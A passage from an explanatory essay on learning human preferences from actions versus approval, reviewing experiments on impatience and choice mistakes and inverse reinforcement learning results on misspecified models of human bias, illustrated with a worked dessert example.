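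To test whether such beliefs affect real judgements, they showed one group of online participants a video of a simulated car driving well and overtaking safely. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that if we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious.

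The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the attention checks, and the final comparison used 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that beliefs about an agent can change approval, but weak evidence about how large this effect is in ordinary data collection.

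These raters need not have been biased, which is what matters for Martin's argument. Someone who happily drives the cliff road may reasonably disapprove when a clumsy learner takes it. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent learned from a simulated rater's comparisons and made some of its moves at random. When half of its moves were random, it earned an average of −7.36 if the rater knew this and −8.45 if the rater assumed it made no random moves. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was 10 per cent random moves, where the agent earned 3.11 if the rater assumed it made none and 1.47 if the rater knew the true rate. A dual-channel learner that removed the rater's caution as bias would sometimes learn a worse policy. Asking people to judge their own actions avoids the problem, because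 the actions and the approval then concern the same person.

### Changing the strength of one bias

A researcher can test a suspected bias by strengthening or weakening it, keeping the options and everything else the same, and predicting whether the difference between the policies will grow or shrink. If the prediction is right, the bias probably causes at least part of the difference. This test is more direct than ruling out rival causes one at a time, which is never quite complete because there may be causes nobody has thought of.

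Suppose we suspect that Nora eats chips because she is impatient. The host could ask her, with the bowl in front of her, whether she wants the same chips at next week's party. The pleasure and the discomfort would then both be in the future, so impatience would no longer favour the pleasure. If she eats tonight's chips and declines next week's, impatience is a likely cause. If she accepts both, she seems to want chips whether or not they are immediate, and her disapproval at breakfast needs another explanation.

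Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, ran an experiment much like this with 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. The researchers asked each person to choose a free snack for the following week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. A week later they returned and let people take any of the snacks, without mentioning the earlier choice. Each visit took place either just after lunch, when most people had eaten enough, or in the late afternoon, when most were hungry. This gave four groups of 50. The last column below follows from the rates of switching in each group.

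| At the first visit | At delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose an unhealthy snack at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Random error of the same size on both visits would have produced similar numbers of switches in each direction. Unequal random error is not a plausible explanation either, because people who were full on both visits went from choosing mostly fruit to mostly unhealthy snacks, and random error would only have brought their choices closer to an even split.

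The experiment also counts against several other explanations. Changes in hunger can't explain the whole gap, since the gap appeared in the two groups whose hunger was the same both times. People wanted to look healthy on both visits, because they chose in front of a researcher each time. Some felt they ought to stick with their original snack, but that would have made the gap smaller. People's tastes could really have changed within a week, but it is hard to see why so many would have changed in the same direction.

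Read and van Leeuwen also predicted that women would show a larger gap than men. Earlier research had found that more women than men saw sweet food as pleasurable but unhealthy, so women should feel more conflict between the two kinds of snack. Men and women chose unhealthy snacks about equally often when choosing ahead, but women took significantly more of them at delivery.

Everyone chose in advance first and on the spot second, so the design can't fully separate the effect of delay from the effect of choosing again. The advance choice for next week also isn't a direct measure of approval, since nobody asked participants which snack they approved of eating. The researchers interpret it as something close to approval because people knew what they would want, and were willing to demand self-control of their future selves but not of their present ones.

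### The same pattern in film rentals

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for impatience in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to its customers. Customers ranked the films they wanted, had up to three at home at a time, and paid no late fees. They were choosing for later when they ranked films, and for the present when they picked which one to watch next. Volunteers scored 500 films on how much they were "should" films, with long-term benefits, and how much they were "want" films, with immediate appeal, and a statistical model extended the scores to the whole catalogue. Documentaries tended to score as "should" films, and horror and comedy as "want" films.

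Over four months, 4,474 customers rented 101,545 DVDs. The team estimated that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about 17 per cent longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. They also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had received one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3 per cent of the time when the first film was the more serious, compared with 11.3 per cent when it was the lighter one. The difference fell to 1.3 percentage points after the team adjusted for differences between customers and in film length.

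The gap moved slightly in the direction expected from impatience. Roughly 11 or 12 of the 13 reversals would have happened anyway, for reasons unrelated to how serious the films were. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because some customers had watched the first film before the second arrived and could not reverse the order. Even so, a learner that attributed every reversal in these records to impatience would usually be wrong.

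Customers may also have had a good reason to wait, such as keeping a documentary for the rare evening when they were in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues argue that if this were the whole explanation, experience shouldn't change the behaviour. But a film one standard deviation further towards "should" stayed at home about 2.1 per cent longer for customers with average rental experience, and about 1.3 per cent longer for those one standard deviation above average. They conclude that customers learned to control their impatience. Customers could also have corrected a mistaken belief by learning how seldom they are in the mood for documentaries. For reversals, the effect of experience was not statistically significant.

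The team also asked 121 DVD renters why they had watched a "want" film before a "should" film they had rented first. Sixty-five per cent said the lighter film was more appealing at the time, and 31 per cent said they were saving the serious one for the right mood. These answers support impatience as the main cause, though a sizeable minority would say their plan was sensible.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

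People may sometimes choose against their preferences because they don't notice what a choice implies. If so, pointing out the implication should bring their choices back in line with their preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this with gambles in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted their choices to follow each of six standard rules of decision theory. One rule is that if you pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. Participants could let a rule make a choice for them, with real money at stake, or make it themselves. About 85 per cent accepted each rule.

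The participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to show that people break these rules. Offered three gambles, someone might pick a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 or a 20 per cent chance of $7, but switch to the chance of $6 when the chance of $7 is removed. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

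People might revise their choices just to please the experimenter. To check for this, the researchers had also offered the opposite of each rule, such as always switching to a different option when one of the losing options disappears. About 10 per cent of people accepted these opposite rules. A second experiment, with 500 people online, tested only the independence rule, which requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with a third. The table shows how people resolved their conflicts.

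| Conflicts with | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six rules, laboratory (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people were much more willing to change their gambles to follow a sensible rule than to follow its opposite, which suggests that they regarded many of their original choices as mistakes. Online, people were equally willing to change their gambles to follow either rule, so those revisions are no evidence that the original choices were mistakes.

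Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data and ran a replication with 451 people that focused on the rule about removing an option. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six. These were the rule about removing an option and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when somebody points them out. If so, a person who leaves two conflicting choices unchanged doesn't necessarily stand by both.

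A revision also doesn't show that the original mistake was a bias. One of the six rules says that if you choose one gamble over another, you should always do so. Of the people who accepted it, 46 per cent broke it at least once, and they changed their gambles in 79 per cent of those conflicts. These inconsistent choices may just be random error. Nielsen and Rehbeck count violations as mistakes whatever their source, and take no position on what it is, but a dual-channel learner has to distinguish random error from bias, because only random error averages out over many choices.

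### Choosing for somebody else

Another way to weaken a bias is to have people choose for someone else. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. If it comes from strong feelings about losing money, it should distort a decision less when the money belongs to a stranger. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, tested this with real payments and a large random sample of the Danish population. When no gamble could lose money, people made the same choices for themselves as for others. When losses were possible, they took more risk for others. The difference appeared only where loss aversion could affect the choice, as we would expect if choosing for others weakens loss aversion in particular.

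In a smaller experiment, *Economic Decisions for Others* (Mengarelli, Moretti and colleagues, 2014) had the same 34 people choose for themselves and for a stranger, and also found less loss aversion in the choices for the stranger. *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) added friends as an intermediate case. When people faced losses, they gambled most for themselves, less for friends and least for strangers, so the effect grew with social distance. With gains, they were equally cautious for themselves and friends, but less cautious for strangers.

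The results are less consistent outside financial decisions. In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference in risk-taking. People took more risk for themselves than for others in medical decisions, but less in decisions about relationships. In financial decisions, they were more cautious with their own gains than with other people's, and more inclined to gamble over their own losses.

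The financial results fit a bias that weakens when people choose for others, because people move closer to treating gains and losses alike. But the results also fit carelessness, since people who care less about the outcome may answer more randomly, which would bring both tendencies closer to an even split without changing any bias. Repeating the choices would help tell these explanations apart. The medical results may have a different cause, such as fear of blame if a risky treatment harms someone else.

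These experiments are relevant to AI because annotators often judge answers meant for other people, but they don't show what happens when people judge their own actions. Choosing for a stranger changes the person's role as well as the strength of the bias, and it is still a choice, even if the person doesn't bear the consequences.

### Whether approval is less biased

Martin wrote that approval is typically less biased than action, or at least differently biased. The evidence better supports the claim that it is differently biased. In the snack experiment, people choosing a week ahead were less affected by impatience but more affected by how hungry they were when they chose. Among those who would be hungry at delivery, 78 per cent chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry at the first visit and 56 per cent if they were full. Among those who would be full at delivery, the figures were 44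 and 26 per cent. Hunger at the first visit had no bearing on how the snack would taste or affect them a week later, so its influence on their choice is a bias on almost any definition.

An approval learner has to allow for this kind of error. Nora may underestimate how much she will want chips at the next party if her host asks straight after dinner, and overestimate it if the host asks when she is hungry. Ratings of AI answers are biased too, so more approval data won't necessarily bring a learner closer to what people want. The learner has to know which conditions distort which signal, and experiments that vary those conditions can reveal some of this.

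Experiments alone can't show whether a bias causes the difference, because a researcher still has to decide what counts as a distortion. The snack experiment is good evidence that people give extra weight to immediate pleasure. Deciding whether that weight is a bias or part of what they prefer requires a normative assumption, of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be derived from behaviour.

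One might therefore object that a considered judgement describes an ideal that the person has no serious wish to live by. Nora may approve of evenings without chips much as other people approve of learning Latin. Franklin and colleagues similarly point out that people may not value calmness or reflection, even though their real preferences are commonly taken to be those they would have after calm reflection with full information. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments, and for them a choice made at the party could be better evidence than a judgement made at breakfast.

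The usual reply is that people revise their choices after reflection. If Nora sees her record, has the chance to change either her eating or her opinion, and changes her eating, then she seems to hold the ideal after all. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory results are the best evidence for this reply, because participants could revise in either direction and the opposite rules measured the pressure to conform. Still, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such methods as involving a sort of "education" or "preaching". It also reports that, in an online study, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their gambles than to drop the independence rule, while those with higher scores did each about equally often. This makes it harder to treat a revision as the product of careful thought.

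Revising a gamble on a screen is also easier than giving up chips. Most of the people in Amsterdam who had planned to eat fruit abandoned the plan when they could have either snack. A fairer test for snacks would show people both their choices side by side, let them change either one, and repeat the question before and after they eat.

Stronger evidence comes from people who restrict their own future choices. Milkman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered former clients of a Philippine bank a savings account designed to hold them to their plans. Women who gave more impatient answers to hypothetical questions were more likely to accept. Someone who takes such an account gives up some freedom to follow their considered judgement, which is hard to explain if that judgement is only an ideal. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the person may not want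 to save or may not expect to need the help.

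## When a difference in bias changes the learned policy

Even if experiments showed that people are more impatient when they act than when they judge, the action learner and the approval learner could still learn the same policy. A policy that takes the best option depends only on which option ranks first, so a difference in bias changes the policy only when it changes which option that is.

### Cake, fruit and salad

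Suppose Nora's host starts offering dessert, and each dessert has a value of

$$\text{value} = \text{now} + \beta \times \text{later}$$

Cake gives Nora +6 now and −9 later, while fruit gives her +2 now and 0 later. Cake is worth 6 − 9β and fruit is worth 2, so cake ranks first when β is below 4/9, or about 0.44.

If Nora's β is 0.6 when she acts and 0.9 when she judges, cake is worth 0.6 to her when she acts and −2.1 when she judges. Both values are below 2, so both learners serve fruit. If her β is 0.3 when she acts and still 0.9 when she judges, cake is worth 3.3 to her when she acts, so the action learner serves cake while the approval learner serves fruit. If her β is 0.3 when she acts and 0.4 when she judges, cake is worth 3.3 and 2.4, so both learners serve cake.

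The size of the difference in β matters less than where it falls. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 has no effect, but the smaller difference between 0.4 and 0.5 would change the dessert.

Whether a difference in β changes the learned policy also depends on the available options. Suppose Nora stays the same, but the host adds a salad that gives her 0 now and +3 later. Before this, the learners with β at 0.6 and 0.9 both ranked fruit first. At 0.6 the salad is worth 1.8, so fruit stays first, but at 0.9 it is worth 2.7 and replaces fruit.

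| β | Cake | Fruit | Salad | Best of cake and fruit | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.9 | Cake | Cake |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 | Cake | Cake |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.8 | Fruit | Fruit |
| 0.9 | −2.1 | 2 | 2.7 | Fruit | Salad |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 3 | Fruit | Salad |

For any two options a and b with different later consequences, the order changes at

$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{now}_a - \text{now}_b}{\text{later}_b - \text{later}_a}$$

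This gives β = 4/9 for cake and fruit, and β = 2/3 for fruit and salad. Cake and salad are equal at β = 1/2, but the policy doesn't change there because both are worth 1.5 and fruit is worth 2. Each value is a straight line in β, so an option that stops being the highest-valued as β rises never becomes the highest-valued again. Ties aside, two learners therefore choose differently exactly when the highest-valued option changes somewhere between their values of β.

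How often the learned policies disagree then depends on how often such a change falls between the two values. The learners at 0.6 and 0.9 disagree at half of the host's dinners if half include salad, and never disagree if none do. A researcher who tested them only on cake and fruit would wrongly conclude that the difference in bias is harmless.

### Agreement and regret

Agreement between the learners is also poor evidence that either is right. At 0.3 and 0.4 both serve cake, which may be bad for Nora. Measuring that harm requires a standard of value. With β = 1 as the standard, cake is worth −3 and fruit 2, so serving cake has a regret of 5. With salad on the menu, the regret is 6 for cake, 1 for fruit and 0 for salad.

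Using β = 1 as the standard counts Nora's later discomfort as fully as her present pleasure, which is a normative assumption. Someone who thinks her wishes at the table should decide could use β = 0.3 instead. Between cake and fruit, cake then has no regret and fruit has a regret of 1.3, so the approval learner is the one making the mistake.

So far Nora has always taken the option she values more, but with a noise parameter λ of 1 she only tends to take it. At a β of 0.3, cake is worth 1.3 more than fruit to her, and she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.3</sup>), or 79 per cent. At 0.9 it is worth 4.1 less, and she picks it less than 2 per cent of the time. At 0.6 she picks it 20 per cent of the time. Her choices at 0.6 and 0.9 therefore differ visibly in the data, though a learner that serves the highest-valued dessert would serve fruit in both cases.

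Regret also depends on how the learner uses these probabilities. A machine that copied Nora's choices at a β of 0.6 would serve cake one time in five, with an average regret of about 1. A machine that fitted a reward function and served the dessert that function rated highest would always serve fruit, with no regret. At a β of 0.3, copying has the lower regret, averaging 3.9, compared with 5 for always serving the dessert she usually picks.

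The bias may also do harm only when the situation changes. An action learner that models Nora as noisy but unbiased assigns cake a total reward of 3.3 and fruit 2, without recording when the pleasure and discomfort occur. If the host asks it to order her dessert for next week, it orders cake. Nora would order fruit at any β above zero, because β then applies to the pleasure as well as the discomfort, as with next week's chips. The cake is then worth β × (6 − 9). To order fruit for her, the learner needs to account for her impatience.

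### Inferring preferences from biased, mistaken people

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner whose model of the person includes impatience and false beliefs. Simulated people walk through a small grid to find somewhere to eat. Like Nora's desserts, each restaurant has an immediate value and a delayed one, which arrives a step later. People discount hyperbolically, weighting a consequence at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means more impatience. This can make them abandon their plans as a temptation gets closer. Their choices are noisy and follow the same exponential formula as before.

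The model allows for two ways of planning. Alice, who is "naive", expects her preferences to stay the same. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth, who is "sophisticated", has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a numerical example of the same distinction. Joining a gym has a value of −1, the workout that follows has a value of −16, and the benefit after that has a value of 30. If the present step has a weight of 1 and the next two have weights of 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 to someone deciding whether to join. Once they have joined, finishing the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated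 person never joins, and a resolute one, who sticks to the original plan, joins and exercises. All three have the same preferences and the same impatience, so knowing how impatient people are isn't enough to explain their behaviour.

Evans and colleagues built a learner that starts with many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, planning type and noise, then calculates how probable each one is, given the route the person took. In one test, the same person eats at the donut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once, after taking Beth's detour. The learner gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A learner that doesn't model impatience infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

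The researchers had no independent record of what this walker preferred, so they compared the learner with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The learner's figure and the judges' figure are both close to an even split. They show that counting visits can mislead, but they are weak evidence that the learner was right.

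The test of false beliefs bears on the previous section's problem of ruling out other causes. In one version, the detour also leads past a closed noodle shop. The walker may have wanted noodles, not known the shop was closed, and settled for the café. When judges had no information about what the walker knew or had chosen before, both they and the model ranked explanations based on false beliefs or on preferences above temptation. When another 120 people had seen earlier trips to the café and knew that the walker was well informed, they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation. The same route is evidence of bias only if the learner has some reason to rule out ignorance.

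### How an error about bias becomes an error about preferences

Many learners assume a value for impatience instead of estimating it, usually one that makes the person unbiased apart from noise. To calculate the effect of this in the dessert example, suppose Nora's β is 0.3 and the host knows everything except how much immediate pleasure she gets from cake. She picks cake over fruit 79 per cent of the time, so the host correctly infers that cake has a total value of 3.3 to her when she chooses.

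If the host assumes that β is 1, solving now − 9 = 3.3 gives an immediate pleasure of 12.3 instead of the true 6. If the host assumes 0.4, solving now − 3.6 = 3.3 gives 6.9. In general, the error in the inferred pleasure is nine times the error in β.

The host then decides what to serve using the β = 1 standard. If the host infers a pleasure of 12.3, cake is worth 3.3 and the host serves it. If the host infers 6.9, cake is worth −2.1 and the host correctly serves fruit. Any assumed β below about 0.86 leads to fruit, so the host can misjudge Nora's impatience badly and still choose the right dessert.

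Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a general result of this kind. Let θ* be the true parameters of the reward function and θ̃ the ones that the learner infers. Let π* be the person's actual policy and π̃ the policy that the learner's model attributes to them. Then, averaged over the data sets the person might produce,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

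The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations s that the person encounters. As the model of the person becomes more accurate, the limit on the error in the inferred reward shrinks in proportion.

The theorem requires that exactly one set of reward parameters fit the data best, and that both policies be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with c measuring how strongly. The second condition roughly excludes people who become less likely to take an action as some reward rises, and then more likely again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues consider this condition natural, but give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

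A further theorem covers impatience in environments with finitely many states and actions. Impatience is modeled with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The divergence between the two policies is at most proportional to the error in this factor. The constant of proportionality grows as either the true or the mistaken factor approaches 1, so the guarantee is weakest for people who look far ahead.

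They also proved a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, that doesn't need the second condition. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This doesn't depend on unusual data, because every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take. But the proof constructs this person by changing their probabilities only at the actions that appear in the data. Impatience shifts behaviour gradually across many situations, so this theorem alone is little reason to worry about it.

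Hong and colleagues then tested the relationship in simulations of people who had false beliefs, were short-sighted or were still learning a task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner located the pad more accurately as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect play towards the way they really played. This is encouraging, but human preferences have many more unknowns than these tasks, in which the learner had to infer only one number, either the position of the pad or, in the grid tasks, the reward at the goal.

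### When behaviour fits several preferences

Suppose the host doesn't know the cake's later effects either. From Nora's choices tonight, the host can learn only that cake has a total value of 3.3 to her. With a β of 0.3, the cake could be worth +6 now and −9 later, or +3.3 now and nothing later. By the β = 1 standard, it is worth −3 in the first case and 3.3 in the second, so the host can't tell whether to serve it, even knowing that her β is 0.3.

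The central result of Skalse and Abate's paper with the gym example concerns tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps, and people who plan in the naive, sophisticated or resolute way but choose with noise. They compare such a person with a standard that uses exponential discounting, where the weight falls by the same factor γ at every step. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which plans never change merely because time has passed. The β = 1 standard is the special case γ = 1.

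They prove that if the person's weight on the next step, relative to the present one, differs from γ, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under the standard. This holds in any such task where people's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one later state. Neither more data from the same task nor perfect knowledge of the person's impatience can distinguish the two reward functions.

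The theorem allows rewards to take any form, so the learner can move value freely between now and later, as the host did with the cake. A host who learned from a doctor that the later effect is −9 would face the easier problem again. Choices at other delays would also help. Suppose Nora orders dessert for next week. If the cake's immediate and later effects are +6 and −9, it is worth −0.9 to her when she orders and fruit is worth 0.6, so she orders fruit. If the effects are +3.3 and 0, the cake is worth 0.99, so she orders cake.

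This approach has some support in other settings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Cao and colleagues reduced the ambiguity for a standard noisy model by combining behaviour from several environments. But a learner doesn't automatically make good use of such variety. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but plan over different lengths of time. The learner must also infer their discount factors. Simple extensions of an existing method allowed degenerate solutions, in which several experts received the same discount factor.

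### Which errors are harmless

An error about noise is much less serious than one about impatience. If Nora's λ is 1 and the host assumes 2, the host infers that cake is worth 0.65 more than fruit instead of 1.3, but still ranks cake above fruit. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this extends to decisions with many steps. With unlimited data and finitely many states and actions, a learner that uses the noisy-choice formula will rank all policies correctly even if it assumes the wrong λ. It has no such guarantee if it makes any other error in its model of the person.

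*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a wrong noise level only rescales the reward. But when people demonstrate a task while slightly mistaken about its objective, the inferred reward contains an error that remains no matter how many demonstrations they give.

A designer may need only the best policy, not a correct ranking of all the others. Skalse and Abate show that a learner using the noisy-choice model still finds the best policy if the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Between cake and fruit, Nora meets this condition at a β of 0.6, since she picks fruit 80 per cent of the time and fruit is best by the β = 1 standard. She doesn't meet it at 0.3. This condition extends the one about first place in the dessert example to long sequences of decisions. If a learner instead assumes that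 people always act optimally, any error in that model removes the theorem's guarantee.

Even a slightly wrong discount factor is more dangerous. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in reverse). If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next, if the reward function can take any form.

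A small error in β can reverse a learner's ranking of two options when the present and later effects of one almost cancel. Suppose someone with a β of 0.99 can do nothing or take an option worth +995 now and −1,000 later. To them the option is worth 995 − 990 = 5, so they take it. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that the option is worth 5, but at β = 1 it is worth 995 − 1,000 = −5, so the learner wrongly ranks it above doing nothing.

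This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' results because the two pairs of results measure different things. The distance that Skalse and Abate use ignores the overall size of the rewards, so reversing a difference of 5 counts as a complete failure. The loss is limited in absolute terms. When someone with a β below 1 takes the option they prefer, their regret by the β = 1 standard is at most (1 − β) times the gap between that option's later consequences and those of the best option. Here the limit is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the regret is 5. For cake and fruit at a β of 0.3, the limit is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, and the regret is again 5.

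Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues' conditions, because several reward functions usually fit the data equally well and it is unclear how often strong log-concavity holds. They add that two reward functions can be close in absolute terms but rank policies in opposite orders. These are fair objections to relying on the positive theorem in general. But the negative theorems are about guarantees, so they don't show that large errors are common, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of them. An approximate β is probably good enough for a designer who knows roughly what the later consequences are, but it is much less safe for one who has to infer those consequences from the same choices.

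### Biases that reveal preferences

A biased person can be easier to learn from than an unbiased one. Suppose the host knows that the cake's later effect is either −5 or −9, and that Nora chooses without noise. With a β of 1, she would value cake at 1 or −3 and pick fruit either way, so the host would learn nothing. With a β of 0.5, she would value it at 3.5 or 1.5, picking cake in the first case and fruit in the second, so the host could learn the later effect from one choice. With a β of 0.3, she would pick cake either way, and the host would learn nothing.

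Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that there are decision problems in which a perfectly rational person's behaviour carries no information about the reward function, while some biased person's behaviour identifies it completely. They proved the same for a person with ordinary choice noise, using problems with one state and two actions. The proofs show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

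Simulations tested whether bias can also help a learner infer the reward function in less contrived cases. They used 20 random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and biases that included impatience, optimism, illusion of control and a form of loss aversion. The learner knew the person's bias and its strength. With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the reward function better from the biased person than from a rational one. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

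In a driving simulation, a learner had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to nearly the same lane change, and the learner did hardly better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed made them swerve off the road to overtake. The learner's average uncertainty then fell to about what it would be if only two of the four reward functions were still possible.

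The benefit depends on the learner having a roughly right model of the bias. When the learner treated biased people as only noisy, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, knowing the type of bias without its strength was better than assuming noise alone, and so was even modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness. This fits the dessert example, where any assumed β below about 0.86 led the host to fruit.

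A difference in bias also complicates the choice between learning from actions and learning from approval. If Nora's β is 0.5 when she acts and 1 when she judges, her approval directly identifies the right dessert, but her actions reveal more about how the cake affects her later. The host would need that information to decide about other menus. All of these results come from simulated people whose biases the researchers defined.

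### Models of real and changing people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fits such a model to people's behaviour and lets the number of steps they look ahead vary with the situation. The data came from 52 people who guided a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who drove on a simulated highway. In episodes the model hadn't seen, its most likely action matched the person's 64.7 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent in the driving task. A standard model that assumes unlimited foresight matched 54.9 and 62.9 per cent of the time.

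The reward function it inferred was nevertheless consistent with the one from the standard model. The improvement was in predicting people's actions, which a model can do without learning what they want. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict when this person will smoke and still be wrong about whether they value smoking.

People can also get better at choosing while a system watches them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries many kinds of film before finding out that they like thrillers. They first assume only that the person's average regret falls towards zero over time. Under this assumption, if the person faces the same decision repeatedly, a system can find good actions by predicting that whatever the person did last is best. The total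 regret of these predictions is at most 1 more than the person's own. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward function, because a person who has settled on thrillers gives little evidence about how they rank everything else.

If the person instead follows the noisy-choice formula, and their estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, the learner can recover the reward function from how often the person chooses each option. Both guarantees apply only if people improve in the long run. Nora, with β = 0.3 and λ = 1, loses an average of 3.9 at every dinner by the β = 1 standard and never improves, so neither guarantee applies to her.

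Approval data have the same problem when most judgements share a bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tested reward models on two data sets in which three out of four responses to each question were biased. With a fixed λ, accuracy was about 2 per cent on one data set and 9 to 10 per cent on the other. When λ varied by question according to a model of cognitive bias, accuracy rose to 67.6 and 49.2 per cent.

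This is compatible with the finding that a wrong λ is harmless, because that finding applies when λ is the same for every choice. Varying λ by question changes how much each answer counts towards a shared reward model, so the learner can give less weight to answers that are probably biased. It still needs some unbiased answers. If every judge preferred the cake because of the same impatience, changing λ would make the learner more or less confident that the cake is better, but would never make it rank the fruit first.

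## Setting up a fair comparison of the two learners

With real people, nobody knows the biases in advance, so the experimenter has to remove as many other differences between the two learners as possible. An experiment with desserts like Nora's could run as follows:

1. Each participant chooses from many small dessert menus and receives the dessert they chose from one of them, drawn at random. Some menus offer desserts for tonight and others offer them for next week, when impatience should matter less.
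2. On another day, the same participant sees the same menus and picks the dessert they would want themselves to choose. Half of the participants do this session first. Some menus come up twice in each session, to measure noise.
3. The researcher sets some menus aside for testing, including new combinations of desserts.
4. Learners of the same design train on the remaining choices and judgements, with a separate noise parameter for each signal. The delivery date is part of what they see.
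5. The researcher counts how often an action learner and an approval learner choose differently on the test menus, and compares this with the disagreement between two learners trained on the same signal.

### The same people facing the same options

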